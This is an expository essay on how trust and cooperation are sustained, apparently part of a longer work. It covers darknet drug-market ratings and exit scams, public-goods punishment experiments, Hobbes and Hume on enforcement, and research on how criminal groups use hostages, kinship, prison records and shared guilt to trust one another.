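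### Ratings in illegal online markets

Illegal online markets offer a clearer test, since a drug buyer can't sue. Silk Road, the first large one, operated from February 2011 to October 2013. Buyers paid in bitcoin, received the drugs by post and rated the seller afterwards. The software hid everyone's identity, so a seller could keep the money without sending the drugs.

*Order without Law* (Przepiorka, Norbutas and Corten, 2017) analysed Silk Road transactions and found that sellers with better ratings charged higher prices and sold their goods faster than sellers with bad ratings or none. This suggests that honest dealing was profitable. But well-rated sellers may also have had better drugs or answered messages faster, so this comparison can't show how much of their success came from their ratings.

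The collapse of another market let researchers separate the two. Evolution and Agora together had more than 90% of the trade in 2014 and early 2015. Evolution suddenly closed in March 2015, and many of its sellers moved to Agora, where they had to start again without a rating. *Dealing with Uncertainty* (Eschenbaum and Liebert, 2021) tracked these sellers by their public encryption keys. Their prices fell by up to 9% on average and recovered after about three months, roughly the time a new seller takes to earn a high rating. The average seller lost $4,800 in revenue. Most had excellent records on Evolution, so the loss probably had little to do with the quality of their drugs.

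That figure is also a rough estimate of what a seller would lose by cheating. A seller with $20,000 of unfilled orders could take the money, return under a new name, and come out ahead even after losing several times $4,800. The actual loss would be higher than in the study, because a cheat would also have to abandon the encryption key and any regular customers. Even so, Eschenbaum and Liebert doubt that exclusion can effectively punish cheats where anyone can return under another name.

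Other studies disagree about how much ratings raise prices. *The Risk Creates the Reward* (Holtkamp, Duxbury and Haynie, 2025) cites a review of research on online markets in which about 41% of studies found that a good reputation had no effect on prices or lowered them. In the paper's own data, from 10,465 exchanges on a later market called Silk Road 3.1, ratings affected prices more for non-prescription drugs than for prescription drugs. Buyers can recognise a branded pill from a photograph, but not heroin. Taylor (2026) found that higher ratings went with higher prices for nearly all products, though the size of the difference varied.

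Ratings can be useful even when the price difference is small. If bad ratings quickly drive dishonest sellers out, the remaining newcomers are fairly safe to buy from, and buyers have less reason to pay extra for an established seller. Eschenbaum and Liebert found that sellers with low ratings tended to leave early.

### Escrow and exit scams

Ratings give the least protection when a buyer places an unusually large order. With the usual payoffs, grim trigger keeps a seller honest if δ is at least 0.5. But if cheating on one large order would bring 25 points instead of 5, δ has to be at least 0.92.

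Markets therefore added escrow. The market holds the buyer's payment and passes it to the seller once the buyer confirms that the goods have arrived. If the buyer and seller disagree, an administrator decides. Silk Road's administrator, who called himself Dread Pirate Roberts, had also tried to encourage good behaviour through shared norms, but Zajacz (2022) concludes that these were too weak to control the misconduct that anonymity allowed.

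Escrow shifts some of the risk to sellers, who have to ship first and wait for their money while the value of bitcoin changes. In *Trust intermediary in a cryptomarket for illegal drugs*, Andrei, Barrera and colleagues (2023) studied 466,714 transactions on the market AlphaBay. They estimated that a listing with escrow sold 5.4 fewer items than a comparable prepaid listing from the same seller. The disadvantage was greater for sellers with many good reviews. Escrow helped sales only for orders above about $1,100, which fits the idea that ratings are enough for small purchases but not large ones.

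Andrei and colleagues suspect that escrow also displaced trust between buyers and sellers. Part of their evidence is that buyers left warmer comments when they had paid in advance. They may be right, but sellers chose which listings to put in escrow, and may have dropped it mainly for products that regular customers were going to buy anyway. That would produce much the same pattern.

The larger problem with escrow is that whoever holds the money can steal it. In March 2015 Evolution stopped letting users withdraw their bitcoins and blamed technical difficulties. Within a week the site disappeared with about $34 million of its users' money, in what is called an exit scam. Traders had not expected it, because Evolution was the largest market and was known for stability and professionalism.

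Evolution's administrators faced the same choice as any seller, but with much more money at stake. They earned commission on every sale while they stayed honest, and they gave up that income when they stole the deposits. If they expected the market to last one more year, they would have needed about $650,000 a week in commission to match what they took. A growing market increases both the deposits and the commission, but fear of arrest reduces only the value of future commission.

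An exit scam is thus a defection in the last round, when there is no later business to lose, and the administrators decide which round is the last. They have to keep the date secret, since users who knew it would withdraw their money first. Agora's administrators could have done the same, but they announced in advance that they were closing in August 2015, apparently because of security concerns. Users of the two markets could not tell beforehand which administrators would treat them honestly.

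### Names, records and the future

A reputation can deter cheating only if it stays attached to the person who earned it. The sociologist Jonathan Lusthaus interviewed former cybercriminals, police officers and security specialists for his book *Industry of Anonymity* (2018). The former cybercriminals said that keeping the same nickname for years could build a valuable reputation but also left a longer trail for the police. Changing it was safer but meant starting again without a reputation. Some avoided this choice by working with people they knew in person, which protected them better against cheating but gave their partners more to tell the police.

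Charging for new identities makes it more expensive to start again under a new name. AlphaBay required a $300 deposit from sellers, but the average drug listing was priced at $938, so a seller could recover the deposit by cheating on a single typical order. Where new names are this cheap, buyers have to be wary of every newcomer, and honest newcomers have to accept lower prices because of earlier cheats.

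The record also has to be accurate. On AlphaBay, sellers had on average 45.5 positive reviews and 0.5 negative ones when they posted a listing. Perhaps nearly all the sellers were honest, but some dissatisfied buyers may not have bothered to complain. Buyers also used to share their experiences on outside websites, but according to *Potential Influences of the Darknet on Illicit Drug Diffusion*, this became harder after police shut down the news site DeepDotWeb and Reddit closed its main forum on darknet markets. Sebagh and Lusthaus (2022) consider having the authorities attack users' reputations directly. If buyers can't tell good sellers from bad ones, the market becomes less efficient even if the police arrest nobody.

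Finally, the reputation has to be worth more than the gain from cheating. Norbutas, Corten and Ruiter (2020) note in *Reputation transferability across contexts* that these markets rarely last longer than a year before they close or the police shut them down. A seller who needs three months to earn a good rating may have less than nine months to profit from it. Carrying a rating to the next market would help, but the sellers who moved from Evolution to Agora lost much of the value of theirs. If a seller expects the market to close next week and plans to use a new name afterwards, a good rating has almost no further value to them.

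## Punishment and outside enforcers

A fine or a prison sentence can deter even a cheat who is about to leave the market and no longer needs a good reputation. But somebody has to catch the cheat and impose the penalty, which takes effort and gives the enforcer power over honest people too.

### What a penalty does to the game

A defector's expected penalty, e, is the chance of detection multiplied by the fine. A fine of 4 points with a 50% chance of detection gives an e of 2, and so does a fine of 20 points with a 10% chance. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting is then worth 5 − e against a cooperator and 1 − e against a defector. Cooperating is still worth 3 against a cooperator and 0 against a defector.

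If e is below 1, defection remains dominant and the penalty only makes the players poorer. At e = 0.9, both defect and get 0.1 points each on average instead of 1. If e is above 2, cooperation is dominant. In between, the game is chicken, as in this table for e = 1.5:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 3.5 |
| **Row defects** | 3.5, 0 | −0.5, −0.5 |

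One player may keep defecting and treat the fines as a running cost, while the other cooperates and gets nothing.

Other payoffs give a different result in the middle range. A player who defects against a cooperator gains T − R, which we can call greed, and a player who defects against a defector avoids a loss of P − S, which we can call fear. In the usual table greed is worth 2 and fear is worth 1, so a rising penalty cancels fear first. With T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, greed is worth 1 and fear is worth 2. At e = 1.5, the payoffs are then:

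| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 2.5 |
| **Row defects** | 2.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

This is a stag hunt. Row does better by cooperating if the chance that Column will cooperate is above 2 − e, which is 50% here. The threshold is 80% at e = 1.2 and 20% at e = 1.8. So a court too weak to make cooperation dominant can still make it possible, but the players have to trust each other enough to try.

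Raising the fine is usually cheaper than catching more people, but a player can't lose more than they own. If the chance of detection is 5%, cooperation is dominant in the usual payoff table only when the fine is above 40 points, which makes the expected fine more than 2 points. A player who owns 20 points faces an expected fine of at most 1 point, which is too low to make cooperation dominant.

### Who pays for punishment

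In the repeated games described earlier, players punished each other by defecting, and they often lost nothing by doing so. Other kinds of punishment require a sacrifice from the punisher. Suppose four farmers share a well and one of them takes too much water, so that each of the others loses 2 points. Any of the three could stop him by giving up 3 points. This would save the three of them 6 points in total, but whoever acted alone would give up 3 points to save 2. They could instead share the 3 points needed to hire a guard, but each would rather let the other two contribute, so solving the first dilemma creates a second one over who bears the burden of punishing.

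If everyone were selfish, nobody would pay to punish a stranger. Fehr and Gächter tested this with 112 students in Zurich in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000). The students played a form of the prisoner's dilemma in groups of four. In each round, everyone received 20 tokens to keep or put into a group project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so contributing a token cost the contributor 0.6 and earned the other three 1.2 between them. If all four contributed everything, each ended the round with 32 tokens. Someone who contributed nothing while the others contributed everything ended with 44.

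The students played ten rounds like this and ten in which they could punish each other after seeing what everyone had given. Each punishment point cut the target's earnings for the round by 10%. One point cost the punisher 1 token, five cost 9 and ten cost 30. Some groups stayed together, while the computer reshuffled others after every round. The table gives average contributions out of 20.

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
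|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled groups, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Reshuffled groups, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fixed groups, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

The last round is the most telling, because players knew that punishing then could bring them no later gain. In the fixed groups, 82.5% of players still gave all 20 tokens in that round when punishment was possible, whereas 53% gave nothing when it wasn't. Fehr and Gächter also ran sessions in which no two players met more than once, and the results were much the same as in the reshuffled groups.

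Players mostly punished people who gave less than the others. In the fixed groups, someone who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, enough to remove about two thirds of their earnings for the round. When players who had held something back were punished, 89% of them gave more in the next round.

But punishment is wasteful, since both sides lose tokens. At first, groups earned less when they could punish than when they couldn't. The fixed groups earned more with punishment from the fourth round on, and about 20% more in the last round. The reshuffled groups earned more with it only in the last two rounds.

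Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008), in *Winners don’t punish*, asked whether punishing benefits the punisher. They had 104 people in Boston play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a 0.75 probability of another round after each one. Cooperating meant paying 1 unit to give the other player 2 units in some sessions and 3 in others. In half the sessions, players had a third move, paying 1 unit to take 4 from the other player.

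| Benefit from cooperation | Cooperation without the third move | Cooperation with it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 21.2% | 52.4% |
| 3 units | 43.0% | 59.7% |

Average earnings were no higher, however, because the cost of punishment used up the gains from extra cooperation. The people who punished most tended to earn least. In the sessions with the smaller benefit, the five highest earners never punished anyone. Successful players tended to respond to defection by defecting, as in tit for tat. Paying to punish often provoked retaliation.

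These games lasted nine rounds at most, which gave players little time to benefit from deterrence. In the same year, Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton compared group games of 10 and 50 rounds and found that punishment clearly raised earnings in the longer ones. Even so, the punisher alone pays the cost, while everyone in the group benefits. Given the example of the farmers at the well, one would expect Dreber and colleagues' result for individuals.

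### Punishing the wrong people

Most of the early experiments took place in Western Europe and the United States. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same game in 16 cities with 1,120 undergraduates. They adapted the design from a second experiment by Fehr and Gächter (2002), in which cooperation flourished when players could punish each other and broke down when they could not. Groups of four played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In the rounds with punishment, a player could pay 1 token to take 3 from another member of the group.

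| City | Average contribution without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

In five of the 16 cities, punishment made no statistically detectable difference to contributions, apparently because many players there punished people who had given at least as much as they had. Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment. It varied far more between cities than the punishment of low contributors did, and people contributed less in cities where it was more common (a rank correlation of −0.90).

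Revenge probably explains part of why players punished high contributors. Players didn't know who had punished them, but they could guess that it was a high contributor, and players who were punished in one round were more likely to punish high contributors in the next.

A penalty deters defection only to the extent that defectors expect to lose more from it than cooperators do. If defectors lose 3 points on average and cooperators lose 1.5, the effective e is 1.5, which is too low to make cooperation dominant in the usual table. If cooperators also lose 3, the penalty has no deterrent effect.

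Antisocial punishment was more severe in countries where the rule of law was weak and where people were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. Herrmann and colleagues think this may help explain why modern states discourage private revenge and do the punishing themselves. The comparison used one group of students per city, so it can't establish what causes what. But it counts against the idea that people manage best by themselves where courts are weakest, since punishment between players often went wrong there.

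### What makes a threat credible

A threat works only if the other player believes it. Suppose Column warns Row that if Row defects, Column will give up 1 point to take 4 points from Row. If Row believes this, Row cooperates, because cooperating earns 3 points and defecting would leave only 1 after the penalty. But once Row has defected, punishing would lower Column's own payoff from 0 to −1, so a selfish Column in a one-shot game would not punish. Row can work this out in advance, so the threat has no effect.

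Punishing can benefit Column if other people are watching. A shopkeeper who spends $200 on prosecuting the theft of a $20 shirt loses money on that case but saves money overall if the prosecution deters more than ten other such thefts. A permanent enforcer's threats are therefore more believable than those of a victim who will never meet another thief.

A player can also give up the option of backing down. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that limiting your own choices can strengthen your position, as when an army burns the bridge behind it and can't retreat. Handing the decision to someone else can have the same effect. For example, a judge who earns the same salary whatever the verdict has no financial reason to let a defendant off to save the expense of a trial.

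Anger can make threats of punishment credible without any planning. In an earlier version of their Zurich paper, Fehr and Gächter (1999) recall the petrol shortage of 1979, when American drivers got into fistfights with queue-jumpers, one of whom was shot dead. The attackers could hardly have expected to profit. But if drivers know that others may lose their temper, they have a reason to wait their turn. The economists Jack Hirshleifer and Robert Frank had proposed in the 1980s that emotions make threats credible in this way, and the punishment in the last round of the Zurich experiments is consistent with their proposal.

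A threat to punish defectors also implies a promise not to harm cooperators. If Row expects to lose 4 points either way, Row might as well defect.

### The enforcer's own temptation

This promise is hard for an enforcer to make, because anyone strong enough to take points from a defector can also take them from a cooperator. Suppose an enforcer can make two players cooperate, so that each earns 3 points a round instead of 1. It can take up to 2 points a round from each player before they would be better off without it. It could also seize all 6 points in one round, but nobody would trust it again.

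If the fee is half a point each, honest enforcement earns 1 point a round, worth 1/(1 − δ). That beats a single seizure of 6 points only if δ is at least 5/6 (about 0.83). If the fee is 1.5 points each, a δ of 0.5 is enough. A well-paid enforcer is therefore easier to trust than a poorly paid one, just as a market's administrators are less likely to steal deposits when they earn a large commission.

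The economist Mancur Olson made a similar argument about rulers in 1993. A bandit who moves from town to town takes everything he finds, since he has no stake in what each town produces next year. A bandit who settles in one town and is the only one collecting does better by taking a regular share and keeping other bandits away. But he stops holding back if he expects to lose power soon, just as cooperation breaks down before a known last round.

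The calculation also assumes that the players can stop dealing with the enforcer. If they can't, the enforcer can repeatedly seize their earnings, leaving just enough to keep them working. Mafia protection raises the same problem, since the customer may have no safe way to refuse it. A second enforcer could watch the first, but then someone has to watch the second. The people under an enforcer could resist it together, but whoever resists first runs the greatest risk, so they face another dilemma over who will take the risk of punishing it.

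### Hobbes and Hume

Thomas Hobbes thought the risk was worth taking. He argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people can't safely rely on agreements unless there is a power to punish those who break them, because whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow. "Covenants, without the sword, are but words," he wrote. His solution was for everyone to submit to a sovereign that promises its subjects nothing in return, so they can't accuse it of breaking an agreement. Hobbes accepted that the sovereign might treat them badly, but he considered civil war much worse. In the example above, he would have let the enforcer keep most of the gains from cooperation rather than have the players go back to 1 point each.

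David Hume gave convention a larger role in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). In a situation close to a stag hunt, two men rowing a boat keep time with each other without having promised to, because neither gets anywhere by rowing alone. Cooperation is harder in his example of two farmers. One farmer's corn is ripe today, the other's will be ripe tomorrow, and each needs the other's help. If the second farmer helps today, the first has no selfish reason to return the favour, so neither helps and both lose part of their harvest. Hume argued that people learn to repay favours, even without affection, because they want more favours later.

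The main difference between Hobbes and Hume is that Hobbes thought reliable agreements depended on a sovereign, whereas Hume thought small societies could develop rules about property and promises before they had any government. Hume didn't think people could manage everything without one, though. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, he wrote, but a thousand can't, because each will try to leave the work to the others. Governments can get such work done. Hobbes, meanwhile, conceded that reputation matters, since a man who breaks his agreements can't expect others to accept him as an ally.

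Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) took the title of *Covenants with and without a Sword* from Hobbes and tested his claim in the laboratory. Players in each group shared a resource, such as a fishery, that paid everyone less if they overused it. In some sessions they could talk, and in others they could pay 5 to 20 cents to fine another player 10 to 80 cents. Elinor Ostrom later summarised this and related work in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*. The table gives her results for the version in which players had the most to gain by breaking an agreement.

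| What players could do | Share of the maximum earnings | Share of choices that broke the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | About zero | No agreement |
| Talk before every round | 62% | 13% |
| Fine each other, without talking | 39%, but fees and fines wiped out the gain | No agreement |
| Talk once, then fine each other | 85%, or 69% after fees and fines | Not given |
| Agree on their own rules and fines | 93% | 4% |

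Talk alone worked far better than Hobbes's argument would suggest. Players couldn't see who had broken an agreement, but complaining loudly about the unknown cheat was often enough to change that person's behaviour. In an easier version of the game, groups that talked earned close to 100% of the maximum. But these players met the same people round after round, much as Hume's farmers would have, so they also had future earnings to protect.

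The last row covers the four groups, out of six, that agreed on their own rules, including the size of the fines. The two that didn't reach an agreement earned 56% of the maximum and had a defection rate of 42%. They may have been less cooperative to begin with, so the rules may not explain the whole difference. In a later experiment with a shared resource, *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, fines between players didn't raise cooperation, but talk and informal agreements did.

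### Whether enforcement destroys trust

If people can cooperate this well just by talking, an enforcer might do harm by giving them less reason to trust each other. Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan tested this in their 2002 paper *The Effects of Contracts on Interpersonal Trust*. In their experiments, people who cooperated under a binding contract tended to credit the contract for the other person's good behaviour, and their trust fell sharply when the contract was no longer available. People with a non-binding contract were more likely to think their partner was trustworthy. This makes sense because a partner who has to cooperate reveals little about what they would do if they had a choice.

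The best-known field evidence comes from *A Fine Is a Price*, by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000). They studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, where a teacher had to stay with the children when parents arrived late. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, roughly $3, for arriving more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals at those centres roughly doubled and stayed at that level after the centres dropped the fine. Little changed at the four centres that never had a fine.

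Gneezy and Rustichini suggested that parents came to see the teacher's extra time as something they could buy. They also raised the possibility that parents had not known what would happen if they were often late, and that the fine showed them the consequences were mild. In either case the fine was small. Suppose guilt acts as a 2.5-point penalty for defecting, which is enough to make cooperation dominant in the usual table. If a 1.5-point fine replaces the guilt, e falls from 2.5 to 1.5 and a player again gains by exploiting a cooperator. A fine above 2 points would restore cooperation, but the player would then cooperate to avoid the fine rather than out of guilt.

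In *More Order with Less Law* (2001), Iris Bohnet, Bruno Frey and Steffen Huck found, in both a model and an experiment, that people kept contracts more often under strong or weak enforcement than under moderate enforcement. When enforcement was weak, people were careful about whom they dealt with, so being trustworthy was an advantage. When it was moderate, they relied on the law although it was not strong enough to deter cheating.

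Later research doesn't support a general rule that enforcement destroys trust. In 2012, Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes reviewed 50 experiments on incentives and found many cases in which incentives made people less willing to act for others' benefit, and some, apparently fewer, in which incentives made them more willing. In a 2017 study, *From Good Institutions to Generous Citizens*, Michael Stagnaro, Antonio Arechar and David Rand had people play a group game with or without a central authority that punished low contributors. Those who had played under the authority gave away more money in a later task where nobody could punish them.

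Stagnaro and colleagues' result is nearly the opposite of Malhotra and Murnighan's, but the two experiments measured different things. Malhotra and Murnighan took away a contract and asked whether people still trusted each other. Stagnaro and colleagues measured generosity, which doesn't depend on expecting anything in return. Someone can pick up the habit of cooperating under an enforcer and still not know whether a particular partner would cooperate once the enforcer has gone.

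## How criminals give one another reasons to trust

In book 1 of Plato's *Republic*, Socrates argues that people who manage to commit a crime together can't be completely unjust, because even a band of thieves needs some justice among its members. He is answering Thrasymachus, who claims that injustice is stronger and more profitable than justice. When Socrates asks whether a gang could achieve anything if its members kept wronging each other, Thrasymachus admits that it couldn't, because they would hate each other and fall out.

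Thieves may treat each other fairly for selfish reasons. A burglar may need the same partners next month. That reason disappears if he won't need them again or if the loot is unusually large. Criminals also have fewer remedies than other people. A robber can't sue an accomplice who runs off with the money. Because criminals have to hide what they do, they have trouble learning who is honest. Their partners have also already shown that they break rules when they benefit from it.

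Paolo Campana, who studies organised crime, describes the resulting mistrust in *A matter of mistrust*, an article for Canada's federal police, the RCMP. Joseph Pistone, an FBI agent who spent six years undercover in the Bonanno mafia family, found little trust even among men who had sworn an oath to each other. Tommaso Buscetta, a Sicilian mafioso who became a state witness, recalled that members rarely took each other's word and were quick to accuse their associates when something went wrong. The threat of violence prevents some cheating, but violence attracts the police and makes everyone in the group nervous.

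### Hostages

Criminals can deter betrayal by exchanging hostages. A hostage is anything of value that a player puts in another's power and loses by betraying them. Suppose two smugglers each hand one over before a deal. If each hostage is worth more than 2 points to its owner, cooperation becomes dominant in the usual payoff table. A fine can have the same effect, but with hostages the smugglers don't need a court.

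Criminals who exchange hostages must trust each other with them. If the hostage is a bag of cash, the holder gains by keeping it even when its owner has behaved well. The best hostage is therefore something its owner values but the holder has no use for. A son fits better than cash, but the holder doesn't profit from harming him, so the threat is credible only if the holder would act out of anger or to impress future partners.

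Drug traffickers have exchanged hostages of this kind. *Sharing Compromising Information as a Cooperative Strategy* (Gambetta and Przepiorka, 2019) quotes the 1992 testimony of Giacomo Lauro, a state witness from Calabria, who said that Colombian cocaine suppliers used to send family members to Europe as hostages, whose lives guaranteed the family's promises, while their Calabrian partners sent hostages to Colombia. Rulers also secured truces and peace treaties with hostages until the early modern period. The British still ceremonially hold a member of parliament at Buckingham Palace while the monarch opens parliament.

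Hostages need food, housing and guards, and someone may rescue them. The boss who decides whether to cheat is also not the one in danger. If a shipment raises T, the payoff for betraying a cooperating partner, from 5 to 25, a boss who has sent his nephew as a hostage must value the nephew at more than 22 points for the threat to deter cheating. His partners can only guess how much he cares about him.

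### Family ties

Relatives can serve as hostages without anyone locking them up. A boss who hires his cousin knows where the cousin's parents and children live, which he may not know about a stranger. By working for the boss, the cousin puts his family at risk as well as himself, because the group may hurt them if he betrays it. A relative may also share in the group's future profits, which gives him another reason to stay loyal.

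Buscetta lost eight relatives, including two sons and a brother, to murders during a war between Sicilian mafia factions in the early 1980s. None of them had a role in the mafia. He later testified against it, and more of his relatives then died. A threat to a man's family restrains him only while the family is alive, so the first murders left Buscetta with less to lose by talking.

Relatives work together more than other members. In *The dynamics of criminal collaboration*, Calderoni, Lerner and Bright (2025) used records from three police investigations of the 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia, between 2006 and 2011. Each investigation covered 592 to 1,056 people and several hundred meetings. They estimated how often a given group of people would meet, allowing for past contacts and for how many of them were leaders. A group made up entirely of relatives met 24 to 49 times as often as a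 similar group with no relatives.

Much of that difference reflected membership of the same local clan. Once Calderoni and colleagues took clans into account, relatives met at 4 to 13 times the rate of non-relatives, while members of the same clan met at 19 to 29 times the rate of people from different clans. The effects of kinship and clan are hard to separate because 'Ndrangheta clans are built from families. Relatives may also meet for reasons that have little to do with trust, such as living near each other.

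The main limit on relying on kin is that a boss has only so many relatives, and some of them will lack the skills the group needs, such as laundering money. To expand beyond the family, the boss has to find some other reason to trust people.

### Prison time and tattoos

In *Codes of the Underworld* (2009), the sociologist Diego Gambetta argues that criminals look to newcomers for signals that a genuine criminal would be willing to send but an impostor wouldn't. Time in prison is one such signal. Few undercover officers would serve several years to improve their cover story, and other inmates can confirm that a man was there and didn't inform on anyone.

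Suppose a reliable partner expects 3 points a round with a discount factor of 0.75, so acceptance by a gang is worth 12 points to him. A cheat plans to take 5 points on the first job and disappear. If the gang rejects them, both get nothing. If anyone who sends a signal loses 8 points by doing so, the reliable partner still gains 4 points overall, while the cheat would lose 3. Any loss between 5 and 12 points deters only the cheat. If the loss is smaller, the cheat sends the signal too, and if it is larger, neither does.

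A prison sentence that someone has already served differs from a hostage because the loss is in the past. Someone who has served ten years doesn't get them back by staying loyal or lose them again by cheating. His partners may learn from the sentence what kind of person he is, but it doesn't give him more to lose by betraying them later. It might even make him more willing to inform, if he would do anything to avoid going back.

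A conspicuous tattoo is partly a signal and partly a bond. Getting one is a much smaller sacrifice for someone who never wanted an honest job than for someone who did. Because the tattoo makes honest work harder to find, a tattooed man who cheats his gang also has fewer alternatives to it. But anyone can pay for a tattoo, so the group has to check whether the wearer earned it. Inmates in Soviet prisons punished men who wore the marks of a rank they didn't hold. Tattoos also help the police identify members.

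### Shared guilt

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Thomas Schelling imagined a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and would like to release his prisoner, but fears that the prisoner would go to the police. The prisoner would happily promise to keep quiet, but both men know he would have no reason to keep the promise once he was free. Schelling suggested that the prisoner confess to something that would leave him open to blackmail. If he had nothing to confess, he could commit a crime in front of the kidnapper, to create "the bond that will ensure his silence".

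The prisoner gives up a secret, and if he betrays his partner, he faces whatever penalty follows its exposure. Gambetta and Przepiorka point out that such a secret has several advantages over an ordinary hostage. Evidence is easier to hide than a person, and the one who made the promise bears the risk himself. The police carry out the punishment at their own expense, without knowing that they are enforcing a deal between criminals. The partners don't need to meet again or hire a mafia to protect the agreement.

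Sometimes only one side hands over evidence, as when a gang makes a recruit commit a crime before admitting him. This leaves the recruit open to blackmail, so he will agree only if he expects a large reward for joining. Two partners who know about each other's crimes are on more equal terms. Noel Biderman, who ran Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, recommended "mutually assured destruction" and advised users to find someone taking the same level of risk.

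Campana and Varese (2013), in *Cooperation in criminal organizations*, looked for this effect in two groups whose phones Italian police had tapped. One was a clan of the Camorra, the Neapolitan mafia, with branches in Scotland and the Netherlands. The other was a Russian group that had moved from Moscow to Rome in the 1990s. The researchers recorded who contacted whom, what they discussed, which members were related, and which had shared information about violent acts. The Camorra data covered 51 members and about 1,400 contacts, and the Russian data covered 22 members and 295 contacts.

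In both groups, members contacted each other more often if they had shared information about violence or were related. Shared knowledge of violence had the larger effect, even in the Camorra clan, which was built around a family. To check that these people weren't simply planning more violence, Campana and Varese also looked at other business, such as finding clean bank accounts, and found the same pattern.

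It is less clear whether the shared secrets caused the cooperation. A careful criminal talks about a murder only with people he already trusts, and he would probably call them more often anyway. Frequent contact is also an imperfect measure of cooperation, since quarrelling associates may phone each other constantly. A passage from the paper, which Henry Farrell quotes in Washington Monthly, gives more direct evidence that criminals use guilt deliberately. When the clan carried out a murder, the Camorra boss had all his men shoot at the same time, each firing at least one shot, so nobody could later report the killing without incriminating himself.

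### An experiment with compromising information

Gambetta and Przepiorka tested the idea with 186 students in Bologna. In each round, two students independently decided whether to start a joint venture. If either stayed out, both got €4.50. If both went in, a coin toss gave one of them control of the proceeds. That student could share, giving each €6.50, or take €8.50 and leave the other with a loss of €1. Two students who both intended to grab the money could expect only €3.75 each, so they were better off staying out.

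The students played eight rounds with changing partners. The 94 who grabbed the money at least three times then received the label "hawk", and the other 92 became "doves". The label served as compromising information about the hawks. In some sessions, a player who knew that a partner was a hawk could pay €0.50 after the round to take €4 from that partner. Two hawks who knew each other's labels could also choose to punish only if the other did.

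When nobody could punish, hawks mostly cheated each other. When the computer revealed everyone's label and players could punish hawks, hawks cooperated with each other more, but still much less than doves did. In the last part of the experiment, players chose whether to reveal their labels, and pairs of hawks who both revealed theirs cooperated about as often as pairs of doves. Loyalty to other hawks can't explain this, because hawks who knew each other's labels still mostly cheated when nobody could punish.

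Most hawks, however, didn't reveal their labels. Gambetta and Przepiorka had expected hawks to do so more often once it made them punishable and therefore trustworthy, but they did so less often. The high rate of cooperation comes from the small group who chose to expose themselves, and they may have been the hawks who understood the game best or most wanted to cooperate.

The threat also relied on some players being vindictive. A hawk who shared the money gave up €2, so a €4 penalty could deter cheating only if the chance of receiving it was above 50%. But a purely selfish hawk would never have paid €0.50 to punish a partner after the round. Real criminals may be more willing than students to take revenge, but an anonymous tip to the police can also expose the person who gives it.

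Shared guilt is hard to establish, because whoever confesses first has no protection against betrayal until the other confesses too. It is also harder to end than a hostage arrangement, in which the hostage can be returned to the family, because no one can be sure that a partner has destroyed every copy of an incriminating photograph.

The secret must also stay hidden from the police. Suppose Row will lose 4 points if an old crime comes to light, and Column will report it if Row defects. If the police would never find out otherwise, Row gains 2 points by defecting against a cooperator but loses 4 when Column reports the crime. But if the police have a 60% chance of discovering the crime anyway, Column's report adds only 1.6 points to Row's expected loss, so Row does better to defect. Shared guilt therefore works best where the police rarely look for offences themselves but reliably punish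 reported ones. An arrest can also end the cooperation if prosecutors offer leniency to the partner who talks first.

### Whether criminals are less cooperative by nature

All these devices would matter less if criminals were as willing to cooperate as anyone else. To test this, the economists Khadjavi and Lange (2013), in *Prisoners and their dilemma*, compared how inmates of a German women's prison and female students played the prisoner's dilemma. The inmates played for coffee and cigarettes and the students for a similar value in cash, according to the magazine Reason.

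When both players chose at the same time, 56% of inmates cooperated, compared with 37% of students. Freethought Blogs' *Real prisoners and the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) also reports that both players cooperated in 30% of inmate pairs and 13% of student pairs. In a second version, where one player chose after seeing the other's move, 63% of the students who moved first cooperated, while the inmates' rate stayed about the same. Inmates and students behaved alike when they moved second. The students seem to have held back in the first version partly because they doubted their partners, since they cooperated much more when a partner could see their move and reciprocate.

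Prisoners don't appear to be unusually selfish in simpler tests either. In a dictator game, one person decides how to divide money with another, who has no say. Engel's *At the Mercy of a Prisoner* cites an earlier dictator game experiment in which prisoners did not give significantly less than other people.

In *Cooperation, Punishment and Organized Crime*, Nese, O'Higgins and colleagues (2016) compared 129 Camorra members in a high-security prison in Naples with 109 ordinary prisoners in another prison nearby and 109 students. Each player had 10 tokens, worth €3 in all, to keep or send to a partner from the same group, and the researchers tripled whatever a player sent. The payoffs in tokens were therefore T = 40, R = 30, P = 10 and S = 0. In a second version, a third member of the group could punish either player, spending one token for every three taken away.

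| | Camorra prisoners | Students | Ordinary prisoners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated when nobody could punish | 87% | 68% | 50% |
| Cooperated when a third person could punish | 65% | 35% | 67% |
| Third persons who punished a player for betraying a cooperator | 96% | 57% | 67% |
| Average number of tokens they took from the betrayer | 29 | 18 | 20 |

In the first version, the Camorra prisoners cooperated more than students or ordinary prisoners, by a wider margin than chance would easily explain. The difference between students and ordinary prisoners could easily be due to chance. Nese and colleagues describe the ordinary prisoners' low rate as in line with Khadjavi and Lange's result, but that study found more cooperation among inmates than among students.

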